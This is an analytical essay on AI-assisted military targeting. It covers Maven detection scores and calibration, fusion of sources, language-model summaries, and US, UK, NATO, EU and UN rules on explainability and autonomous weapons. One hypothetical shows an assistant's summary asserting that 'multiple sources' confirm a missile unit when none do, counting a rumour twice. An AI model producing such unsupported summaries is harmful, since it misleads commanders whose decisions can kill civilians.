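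Next, a computer-vision model searches the image for tiny objects. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director from 2022 to 2025, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain* that his agency looks for things that fill about 0.00002 percent of the picture, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise. In a billion-pixel image, that would be about 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide.

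A detection model typically returns a box around each candidate and a score for each type of object in its training data. Suppose an object scores 0.62 as a mobile missile launcher, 0.30 as a fuel truck and 0.08 as anything else. If the threshold for display is 0.50, the object appears on the screen in a box labelled as a launcher. The screen doesn't show that the object could be a fuel truck, although a score of 0.30 makes that a serious possibility. With a threshold of 0.65, the system would not have displayed the object.

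The list of types can remove even more information than the threshold. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson described an early case in which Microsoft found it too hard to tell subclasses apart in drone video and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. Some objects covered as few as three pixels. The military had wanted to distinguish men, women and children, but no later step could recover that distinction from a box labelled "person". Manson stressed that the algorithms have improved since.

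She said targets appear on the map as white dots with information attached, such as elevation, coordinates, what is at the spot and whether it is friendly. Whitworth said Maven gives the officer who authorises an attack "levels of confidence". Neither said whether the model's score stays attached to the dot, or whether the officer sees the confidence level as a number, a colour or an analyst's words. If the dot carries only the label, the officer cannot use it to distinguish a launcher the model scored at 0.62 from one it scored at 0.97.

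Showing the score would help only if it is calibrated, as people assume it is. In a calibrated model, roughly 62% of the detections that score about 0.62 are correct. Models are often poorly calibrated, particularly in conditions unlike their training data. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. An officer who had seen only the scores might have had no warning. NGA now has a standard "model card", which summarizes what a model is for and how it performs, and by 2025 the agency had accredited two models, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. The card can record that a model performs badly in snow, but an officer viewing a detection in a snowy town needs that warning on the map.

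The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, by targeting officer Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, describes how analysts accept or reject the model's detections and developers use these responses to improve it. However, a rejection alone doesn't include the reason. The object may have been a fuel truck, an inflatable decoy or a launcher that another analyst had already marked, and each requires a different fix.

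### Combining sources

Fusion means combining reports from different sensors into a single picture. The software or an analyst first has to decide whether two reports concern the same object. Say someone intercepted a call from an enemy missile crew forty minutes before the satellite pass and located the phone to within two kilometres. If the system attaches the call to the object beside the warehouse, the dot now appears to have two independent sources. But that link is only a guess based on distance and time, and there may be a dozen other trucks within two kilometres.

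According to CSIS, analysts used to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Putting everything on one map makes contradictions easier to notice. If a drone video shows civilians loading fuel at the warehouse, an analyst is more likely to connect it with the radar detection when she can see both together.

Combined data can also make one source look like two. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* confirms that Maven detections feed into multiple other platforms. Suppose one of those platforms displays a detection as its own report, which then returns to Maven. An analyst who begins with a 20% chance that the object is a launcher has odds of 1 to 4. A report that is six times as likely if the object is a launcher than if it is not raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. If she unknowingly counts the report twice, the odds become 36 to 4, or 90%. Intelligence officers call this circular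 reporting, and it long predates machine learning. The remedy is to attach the original image's identifier to every copy so that software can recognise the repeat.

### From detection to strike

A detected launcher becomes a target when staff decide it meets the commander's criteria. Chabrier-Montijo describes how this worked in the 18th Airborne Corps in 2023. As soon as a model had processed an image, the detections appeared on a live map layer that the whole staff could see. The artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts then compared them with three documents the commander had already approved. The high-payoff target list identifies the types of enemy equipment most worth attacking. Target selection standards set requirements such as how recent and accurate a location must be, and the attack guidance matrix specifies when and how to attack each type.

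These documents are the most readable part of the process because, like the scorecard for weapons sites, they are rules that a person can follow and dispute. But they are applied to the label, so a doubtful observation becomes a pass or a fail. If the standards require a location less than 30 minutes old and accurate to 100 metres, the object beside the warehouse may pass both tests even though it has a 30% score as a fuel truck. The documents also give reasons for attacking launchers in general, but no evidence that this object is a launcher.

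Targets that pass go to a queue called Target Workbench, where staff rank them by priority. Some need additional approval because they carry political risk or risk to civilians. In a January 2023 exercise, the corps completed this sensitive-target review within two hours.

Maven can then suggest how to attack. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detection and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options, which requires weighing one advantage against another. Suppose a jet could reach the warehouse in 8 minutes with a large bomb and a drone could reach it in 20 minutes with a small missile. A ranking that gives most weight to time would put the jet first. If families live next door, the drone may be the better choice, and waiting for another image may be better than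 either. CSIS notes that Maven shows information about civilian populations in the same interface, but doesn't say whether the ranking uses it.

A ranking can also leave out later needs. The best missile for today's target may be one that a commander will need more urgently in two months. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in September 2026 that the war with Iran had revealed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions.

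Finally, the request goes up the chain of command for approval in the same software. The approving officer can open the original image or call the analyst, so she could still find out about the fuel truck. Whether she does depends on what the screen shows by default and how many requests are waiting. Toh and Ayoub warn of automation bias among commanders.

After approval, the target's details go to the Army's artillery-control software or over a military data link to aircraft. During the 2023 exercise, a B-52 dropped live bombs at Fort Liberty in North Carolina on a target sent this way. The crew needs the target's location and description, but it cannot reconsider the score and has to trust that someone did so earlier.

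Stanley said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right." Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to error, and a mistyped coordinate can kill people just as a mislabelled target can. But each manual transfer also gave another person a chance to look at the detection and object. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. It cites the performance of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, who matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. This is good evidence that the software saves labour, but it doesn't show whether 20 people catch as many mistakes as the larger cell did.

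### What language models add

Sean Batir, NGA's chief technology officer for Maven until 2025, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An unnamed NGA official told her that language models make targeting five times faster. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list tools for asking questions about uploaded documents, building assistants and creating automated functions without writing code.

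In a 2023 public demonstration by Palantir, a mock-up of planned features, an analyst asks about battlefield conditions in ordinary English, gets several proposed plans and moves one forward in the same window. In a March 2026 blog post, the company described an assistant that takes detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. Both are vendor illustrations and include no measure of how often the advice is right.

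Assistants of this type usually first search the available records for passages related to the question. The software adds those passages to the question, and the model generates an answer from the combined text. CSIS does not describe how Maven's assistants handle this step or how they cite their sources.

Suppose an officer asks what is happening at the warehouse, and the search returns three items. The first is the radar detection, with its score of 0.62. The second is a report from an untested informant, who heard that a missile unit had moved into the district. The third is a social media post that repeats the informant's rumour. The model generates the answer "Multiple sources indicate that a missile unit is operating from the warehouse."

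No item contains that claim. The informant mentioned the district but not the building, the post adds nothing to his report, and the detection may be a fuel truck. The summary sentence combines the three items, leaves out their weaknesses and counts the rumour twice. A dot on a map looks incomplete, so an officer knows to ask what evidence is behind it, whereas the summary reads as if someone has already asked.

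Linking each sentence to its sources would help a great deal. The officer could open the informant's report and see that it never mentions a warehouse. But she would have to open it, because a link to a relevant document doesn't prove that the document supports the sentence. Links also leave out whatever the search failed to find. If the drone video of civilians loading fuel is labeled "commercial activity", a search for missile units may miss it, and the officer couldn't tell from the answer that anything was missing.

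A similar problem affects recommended courses of action. An engineer can test the ranking of aircraft by varying quantities such as distance and fuel to see what changes. A language model's ranking of plans has no such short list of inputs, and the persuasive paragraph it writes for each plan, like other reasons it gives on request, may not reflect how it produced the ranking.

The tool for building functions without code could hide a language model's judgment even more thoroughly. A staff officer might create a function that reads intercepted messages and marks each sender as "hostile" or "unclear". If these labels then appear as a column in a table, the next user may treat them as data and never learn that a model wrote them. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026, any such function would have switched to a different model and perhaps given different answers. Tracing how a label was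 produced therefore requires a record of both the instructions and the model version.

There is still a good case for using these tools. People also lose sources when they summarize, and a tired staff officer may misread the informant's report in the same way. No one can read everything from 179 feeds. An officer can ask an assistant to list the evidence against the launcher, which takes seconds and might turn up the fuel truck. This is safer than asking for a conclusion because she can check each item herself and a bad answer does little harm, but it depends on someone thinking to ask.

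### What analysts have to show

Intelligence analysts already have rules against summaries like the one about the warehouse. Congress called for common analytic standards in 2004, after the failures before the September 2001 attacks and the invasion of Iraq. The main statement of these standards, the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. Its other standards include clear argument, relevance and accuracy.

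The directive gives probability words fixed ranges. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "very unlikely" 5 to 20%. Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst may think an event very likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant. Under the directive, she should not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

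Machine learning makes that confusion more likely, because engineers often call a model's score its confidence. The score also doesn't translate directly into the directive's probability words. Suppose the developers of the weapons-site model that gave a building 0.93 had calibrated it on test images, half of which showed real sites. That score then multiplies the odds of a site by about 13. If only one building in 100 is a weapons site in the region where analysts use the model, the probability is still only about 12%, because real sites are rare there, just as most diversion alarms are false because diversion is rare. Under the directive, an analyst should call a weapons site "very unlikely", but an analyst who read the score as a probability would write "very likely".

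The table compares the directive's main demands with what machines can supply.

| What the directive asks for | A machine-made detection report | A language model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and credibility of sources | The exact sensor, time and model version, and error rates if someone has measured them in similar scenes | Links to documents, which a reader must check against each sentence |
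| Uncertainty and the reasons for it | A probability, if it is calibrated for the region, with little about the reasons | Words such as "likely", which may not rest on any estimate |
| Evidence kept apart from judgment | The original image beside the label, since "launcher" is already a judgment | Separate headings on request, though the model may put a claim under the wrong one |
| Alternatives | The next most probable type of object | Plausible alternatives on request, with no assurance that they affected the conclusion |

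A detection report can do better than a human analyst on the first row, because software can record its source exactly every time. It does worst on alternatives. The detector's second-best label might be "fuel truck", but the important alternative may be that the launcher is a decoy or that its crew is moving it under a ceasefire agreement. Those possibilities concern people's intentions and are not in the detector's list of objects.

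A language model, by contrast, can fill every heading that the directive requires, including a paragraph on decoys. A reviewer who checks only whether the paragraph is there would pass it. Human analysts can also add an alternative just to meet the requirement, but a reviewer can ask them what evidence would change their minds and hold them responsible for the answer. A better test for machine-written analysis would be to remove or reverse a source and see whether the conclusion changes as it should.

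The directive governs analysis, so it seems reasonable to exempt a count of ships in a harbour as mere observation. It is harder to exempt an identification used for targeting, such as "one launcher beside the warehouse". Whitworth described NGA's identifications as helping a decision-maker distinguish combatants from noncombatants, which is about as consequential a judgment as an analyst can make.

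### Intelligence without human hands

NGA has already distributed products that, according to Whitworth, no human worked on. He suggested that they were circulating at the highest levels of government. Freedberg (2025) reported that the agency had created a standard label for them, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Software fills in a matrix on each product's label to show whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or both. A spokesperson declined to release an example or the full wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the label also gives error rates or the age of the image.

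Whitworth wanted the label to let commanders, the defence secretary and the president assess the product and "possibly ask additional questions." That is sensible, since a reader who knows that no analyst was involved can at least ask for one. But the label identifies the product's author without indicating how reliable that author is. Questions about an ordinary report go to the analyst who wrote it. For a product without an analyst, NGA would have to assign someone who knows both the model and the place, and that person would need to see the original image.

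In the same talk, Whitworth said a human might need to double-check the model in situations such as targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. He defined his agency's whole mission by these three tasks at the Council on Foreign Relations. If all three need a human check, products made entirely by machine should be limited to routine matters or early notices that an analyst will follow up.

In September 2025 Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that used language models. Fully automated products had been going out since at least the previous June, so the change was the use of language models, which brings the risks that the warehouse summary illustrates.

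It is unclear whether NGA met the date, as it does not appear to have announced publicly that the language-model products began on time, or that it dropped or postponed them. On 16 June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described a more traditional division of labour, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Computer vision goes through the images first and helps analysts know which ones to look at. The analysts then work out what the images mean, and their observations go back into the AI systems as data. Baker was describing how analysts work, so his account does not rule out a separate stream of automated reports. Whitworth left in November 2025, and his successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, asked Congress for more AI funding to process "exponentially increasing volumes" of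 data, in the *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* on the 2027 budget.

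## What laws and policies require

A White House framework issued in October 2024 barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI unless readers could recognise it as such. It therefore required a warning like the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's label for machine-generated intelligence, which became public in 2025. President Donald Trump rescinded the framework on 5 June 2026, so it no longer obliges the agency to use the label, though the agency still can.

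Executive policies set much of what American agencies must explain or record about AI. A president or department secretary can rewrite these policies without a vote in Congress, and people harmed by a breach generally cannot sue over it. The laws of war and Acts of Congress apply regardless of these policies, but they rarely specify what an agency should be able to explain about a model. The policies do specify this, but usually with qualifiers such as "appropriate", which let the agency decide how much explanation is enough.

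### American rules before 2026

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

That wording covers how developers built a system more clearly than what the system did in a particular case. An investigator looking into a strike on the warehouse could expect to learn which images the developers used to train the launcher model. The principle doesn't clearly entitle her to learn that the object scored 0.62 as a launcher and 0.30 as a fuel truck, or which of those numbers the approving officer saw. The principles apply to the whole department and don't designate an official who can waive them. The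 department has little need for a waiver, since it decides who the relevant personnel are and how much understanding is appropriate.

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, issued six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, warfighters' trust, the purchase and upkeep of AI products, the setting of requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. The tenet on trust matters most for the officer at the warehouse. It calls for a testing framework that includes "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". A confidence metric could have put the 0.62 on her screen, but it would not have explained how the model reached that number. The number would have been useful only if someone had checked the model's calibration in similar scenes.

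The intelligence agencies adopted their own principles in July 2020, promising "appropriate transparency to the public and our customers" about their AI. The accompanying ethics framework goes further than the Pentagon's principles. It calls for staff to use explainable methods "to the extent practicable", so that users and overseers can understand how and why a system generated its outputs. Staff should also document a model's purpose and limits, and track its versions and changes. An agency that followed all of this would have both explainability and traceability. But the framework is a guide for staff to apply with judgment, and the people who want to use a black-box model often decide whether an explainable one is practicable.

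Weapons have a stricter rule, Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and revised it in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target, and then let the weapon find targets within those limits without a person approving each attack.

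The directive also requires controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators" and calls for technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote in a June 2026 letter to the Pentagon that the directive's other safeguards require weapons to function as expected, operate within geographical limits and allow people to terminate their use (Gallego, 2026). Anyone who authorises or operates the weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

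Three senior officials have to approve a weapon before development and three before fielding, unless it is in an exempt category, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

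The scope of the directive is also open to dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because "no one can agree on what 'autonomous weapons' means". The definitions matter for systems such as Maven, which counts as decision-support software because an officer approves each strike. Maven can therefore shape the whole attack without the review that an autonomous drone would need.

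The framework accompanying President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, covered decision-support systems. It prohibited some uses outright, such as removing people from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons, and allowed others only if agencies met certain conditions. For example, agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

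For a further group of "high-impact" uses, agencies had to write an assessment of the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data quality. They also had to test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it, train its operators to avoid automation bias and list it in an annual inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices for a particular system, but only after determining in writing that following them would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations.

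None of this required an agency to explain every output. But an investigator could have asked for the written assessment, or for the waiver if the agency had waived the assessment.

### Speed first

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that Congress has not put into law. He also called for contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a company's models.

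The 2020 principles, the 2021 tenets and Directive 3000.09 are not statutes, so on a plain reading the board could waive a test that only department policy requires, or the requirement for auditable documentation. It cannot waive the law of war or an Act of Congress.

The requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which was still the Pentagon's core policy on such weapons in June, when Gallego wrote his letter. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the change in claiming that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement. Giving a board the power to waive a requirement weakens it, but the requirement still applies until the board uses that power.

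The strategy rests on a serious argument that delay also harms people, and that risk assessments rarely include this harm. If a new tool would prevent mistyped coordinates and its documentation takes three months, people may die in those months from mistakes the tool would have caught. A department that counts only the harm done by software it has fielded will be too slow to replace bad manual processes. The argument works best for tools with measured benefits. Without a measurement, nobody knows whether the delay is causing deaths or preventing them, and testing is one of the barriers that the board may remove.

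### The four words of Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, replaced Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which includes the 2024 framework. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and sets out four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, so it also covers the Department of Energy offices that sponsor the nuclear laboratories.

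The assurance pillar requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines all four words:

- Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions".
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives.
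- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to correct it when necessary.

Explainability is not among them, and the words "explainable", "traceable" and "transparent" do not appear in the memorandum at all.

Suppose the launcher model finds 95 of 100 launchers in desert tests but only 60 of 100 in snow. If the "given conditions" are deserts, the developers can call it reliable, but it is not robust because it performs poorly in snow. Steerability means that they can retrain it to correct this weakness. Controllability means that somebody monitors its results in use and can restrict it to deserts in the meantime. Meeting these requirements would make the model better, but it would not tell the officer at the warehouse that this object may be a fuel truck, or why the model preferred "launcher".

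Some of the definitions are more demanding than they look. To monitor outcomes, an agency has to find out what the detected objects really were, which is fairly easy when an analyst can order another image and much harder after a bomb has destroyed the object. An agency that took the word "outcomes" seriously would have to keep the original detection and compare it with whatever investigators later learned about the site. The memorandum does not specify such a record, so an agency could also read the definition as requiring little more than a dashboard and a way to turn the system off.

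The memorandum's call for robustness is a change of approach, because it asks for systems that perform beyond the conditions they were designed for. The Pentagon's 2020 principles called for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within them, and under NIST's principle of knowledge limits, a system should run only in the conditions it was designed for. Robustness is a sensible requirement in war, where an enemy chooses the conditions. But testers can try only the unfamiliar conditions they think of, and a model that keeps giving confident answers in unfamiliar conditions may be more dangerous than one that stops answering.

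The assurance pillar also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system they depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This is mainly meant to stop vendors from switching off or restricting their products, but it is useful for traceability too. If a company has to tell the government about such changes to a model, an investigator has a better chance of finding out which version labelled the intercepted messages that a commander relied on.

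The table compares the main requirements of the two memoranda, counting the 2024 framework as part of the older one.

| Subject | Memorandum 25 (2024) | Memorandum 11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities of the system | Agencies manage a list of risks, including poor performance and lack of transparency | "Reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" |
| Work before use | For high-impact uses, realistic tests and a written assessment of purpose, benefits, risks and data | "Rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification, with standard methods to follow |
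| Prohibited uses | A detailed list, including some uses in nuclear decisions and untested casualty estimates | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Intelligence produced by AI alone | Readers must receive a warning | No specific rule |
| Records | An annual inventory of high-impact uses | No general inventory, though the governance policy must include reporting requirements |
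| Operators | Training, including on automation bias, and human oversight | A training curriculum that covers the capabilities and limitations of AI |
| Waivers | A chief AI officer can waive risk practices for one system, in writing | An agency head can keep a contractor that breaches the policy, for up to a year |

The two kinds of waiver reflect different priorities. In 2024 the White House required agencies to explain in writing why they had skipped a safeguard, while in 2026 it required them to explain why they had kept working with a company that repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads must report the 2026 exceptions to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. The memorandum provides no waiver for the four required qualities, but it also doesn't set a minimum standard for them.

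One argument for the new text is that the old one never guaranteed anyone an explanation. It qualified its obligations with words like "appropriate" and "practicable", so an agency could meet them with a training course. Testers can also measure reliability, and a false explanation can do more harm than none. If the methods due in October set real thresholds, a launcher model might face a harder test under Memorandum 11 than it did under Memorandum 25.

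That defence is strongest for vehicles and weakest for secret weapons programmes, where there are too few real cases to measure reliability. An agency following the memorandum has to use simulations instead. It may also examine the model's reasons, but the memorandum gives it no incentive to fund that work. The memorandum's research priorities are the same four qualities, so researchers seeking funding for explanation tools have to show that the tools contribute to one of them.

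For an investigator, the written assessment may be the most important loss. An agency that had to record the quality of its training data before fielding a model could not easily claim later that nobody knew about flaws in the data. A test report can contain the same information, but only if the testers looked for it.

### What the accountability pillar demands

Commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" under Memorandum 11. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised this as making commanders at every level "personally accountable", but the memorandum does not use the word "personally".

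The sentence holds them accountable for "these obligations", and the sentences before it forbid censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and protect the constitutional rights and privacy of Americans. The pillar therefore protects Americans' privacy more explicitly than it protects civilians abroad who live near the target of a strike. The assurance pillar gives those civilians some protection, because it requires systems to comply with applicable laws, including the law of war. Commanders were already responsible under that law, but nothing in the pillar requires them to keep the evidence that an inquiry into a strike would need.

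The pillar does not mention traceability, but agencies will need some records to meet even its narrower demands. Suppose a tool searches location data and a member of Congress asks whether it tracked protesters in Ohio. To show that it did not, the agency would need a log of who searched for what, and under which authority. An explanation of how the tool ranks its results would not help. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so it is up to officials and legislators to ask for the log.

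It is unclear where the Pentagon's 2020 principles and the intelligence agencies' principles now stand. Both are four years older than Memorandum 25, so it would be odd to treat them as guidance associated with it, and Memorandum 11 does not mention them. However, agencies must update "all relevant policies and guidance" to match Memorandum 11 and review them every year. The word "traceable" can stay, because nothing in the memorandum contradicts it, but officials who want to drop it could use the update to do so.

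### The documents due in September and October

Three documents should settle what Memorandum 11 means in practice. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. By the same day, the White House budget office and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems had to issue a policy governing AI in those systems. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods.

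In late November it was still unclear whether the directive, the governance policy or the test methods existed in final form, and their contents were not public. The order was to "issue" the directive and the governance policy, so if they have not appeared, they are either late or restricted. The test methods only had to reach two White House officials "for review prior to publication, where appropriate", so they may have met the deadline without being published. A classified annex, also due in September, may contain rules on subjects that the public text leaves out, such as nuclear decisions.

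The governance policy could restore much of what the White House rescinded in June. The memorandum calls for it to match, "to the extent appropriate", the rules for civilian agencies in M-25-21, a budget office memorandum of April 2025. Those rules require impact assessments, testing before use, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact AI. If the new policy copies them, it will bring back the written assessment under another name. If it treats little of this as appropriate for national security, agencies will have only the four words and the testers' interpretation of them.

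Gallego feared that a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09 could speed up fielding, compress testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The memorandum does not order any of these, and a cautious drafter could use its call for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command to keep the present safeguards. But respect for the chain of command protects commanders' authority over a weapon, while the directive's requirement for human judgment concerns how well they use that authority. A revised directive could keep commanders in charge while giving them less to base their decisions on. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The revised directive would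 be the natural place for them.

### NATO, Britain and the European Union

NATO's members, including the United States, agreed on six principles for military AI in October 2021. Under one of them, "explainability and traceability", AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". Despite its name, this principle does not require a reason for each output. An alliance or national body could satisfy it by reviewing how developers built and tested a system.

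The principles are a political commitment that each country applies to its own forces. No court enforces them, and they contain so few firm duties that nobody needs the power to waive them. They could still cause friction between allies. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and under the principles a Dutch or German officer who uses it can ask how it works. An American colleague can answer with test results under Memorandum 11. Whether that answer is enough depends on what the officer's own government means by "appropriately understandable".

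Britain asks for more at an earlier stage. Its defence ministry published five principles in 2022 and turned them into internal rules in November 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI. The principle of understanding requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and that the means of achieving this be "an explicit part of system design". Before signing a contract for an AI system that detects launchers, a team has to decide how the operator will understand a detection, perhaps through a marked image, a list of conditions in which the model fails, or a week of training.

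JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff and affects suppliers through their contracts. Senior officers for responsible AI in the main parts of the ministry must ensure that projects comply. The policy does not promise openness to everyone, and the 2022 principles state that absolute transparency about the workings of every system is "neither desirable nor practicable". The ministry decides what "appropriately" means, as the Pentagon does under the American texts.

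The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law on explaining AI. It requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. Some people affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of AI's role in it. But the Act does not apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This is partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

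The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who makes or owns it. The Act does not apply when a company sells image-recognition software to an army for finding launchers, but if the company also sells the software to a police force for a high-risk use, it has to meet the Act's requirements for that use. A company that serves both markets may find it cheaper to build one version with proper logs, which could also benefit soldiers. People targeted with the help of an army's AI have no right to an explanation under the Act. They must rely on the laws of war and on whatever their own or the attacking country's courts allow.

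### The UN text on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all member states, drafted elements of a possible agreement. Any state can block a decision, so the text contains only wording that no government opposed strongly enough to block.

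The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Maven falls outside this description as long as an officer approves the strike. The draft would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that forces cannot use lawfully. It would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

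That last test concerns what a weapon will do, and a commander can sometimes apply it without any explanation of the weapon's decisions. For example, if a drone attacks only radars transmitting on a certain frequency, in an empty stretch of desert, for 30 minutes, she can predict its effects quite well from a map. If the drone instead flies over a town and uses a camera to recognise launchers, its effects depend on what its model has learned to classify as a launcher. She will then need test results from similar towns or some account of the features the model relies on.

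Under the December draft, states "should" ensure, through testing and training, that those responsible for a weapon understand its capabilities and limitations. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", do what they can to prevent automation bias, and ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations. The draft is firmer about possible violations, which states "must" have effective internal means of investigating. It never mentions a log, but an investigator could hardly work without one, so this duty implies a record, much as the American accountability pillar does.

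An earlier version was more explicit, asking states to ensure that the effects of these weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December draft left this out, and Human Rights Watch asked for its return in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three more drafts between June and September. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to preserve provisions on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons, so the four terms had returned by the group's last session.

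The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had made other changes the day before. He edited the drafts, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). In an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but did not oppose the draft.

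The chair also amended a paragraph because, he told delegates, "an understanding is difficult to ensure". He was probably referring to the measure on a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Under the new wording, states would have to ensure only that something "can be understood". A state could comply by supplying a clear manual, whether or not the officer in charge had understood it. The change is defensible, though, because no government can guarantee what an officer understands, and one that promised to do so would probably end up tracking who had completed training.

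Delegates argued longest about control. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A September version changed this to "control and human judgment", which raises the question of whether the control has to be human. Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the new one because it was clear from the text that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use, according to a separate United Nations transcript. Two diplomats told Reuters reporter Le Poidevin that the United States had made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft.

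The states reached consensus on a non-binding text overnight on 4–5 September. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, complained that it had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Her organisation thought that states had weakened both the definition and the measures to protect civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross had warned against such weakening in August and called the definition the foundation for every later provision (ICRC, 2026).

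Delegates reportedly removed a measure on human verification of targets, along with the words "predictably" and "reliably". It is unclear whether "traceable" and "explainable" remain in the text. If the final text omits human verification, a state could comply by having a person set the area and the type of target, such as a launcher, beforehand. Nobody would have to check that the object in the camera's view is a launcher before the weapon fires. Removing "predictably" and "reliably" might matter less where the text still prohibits attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate, because a commander cannot anticipate the effects of an unreliable weapon. But with those words, testers and lawyers would have had something definite to measure.

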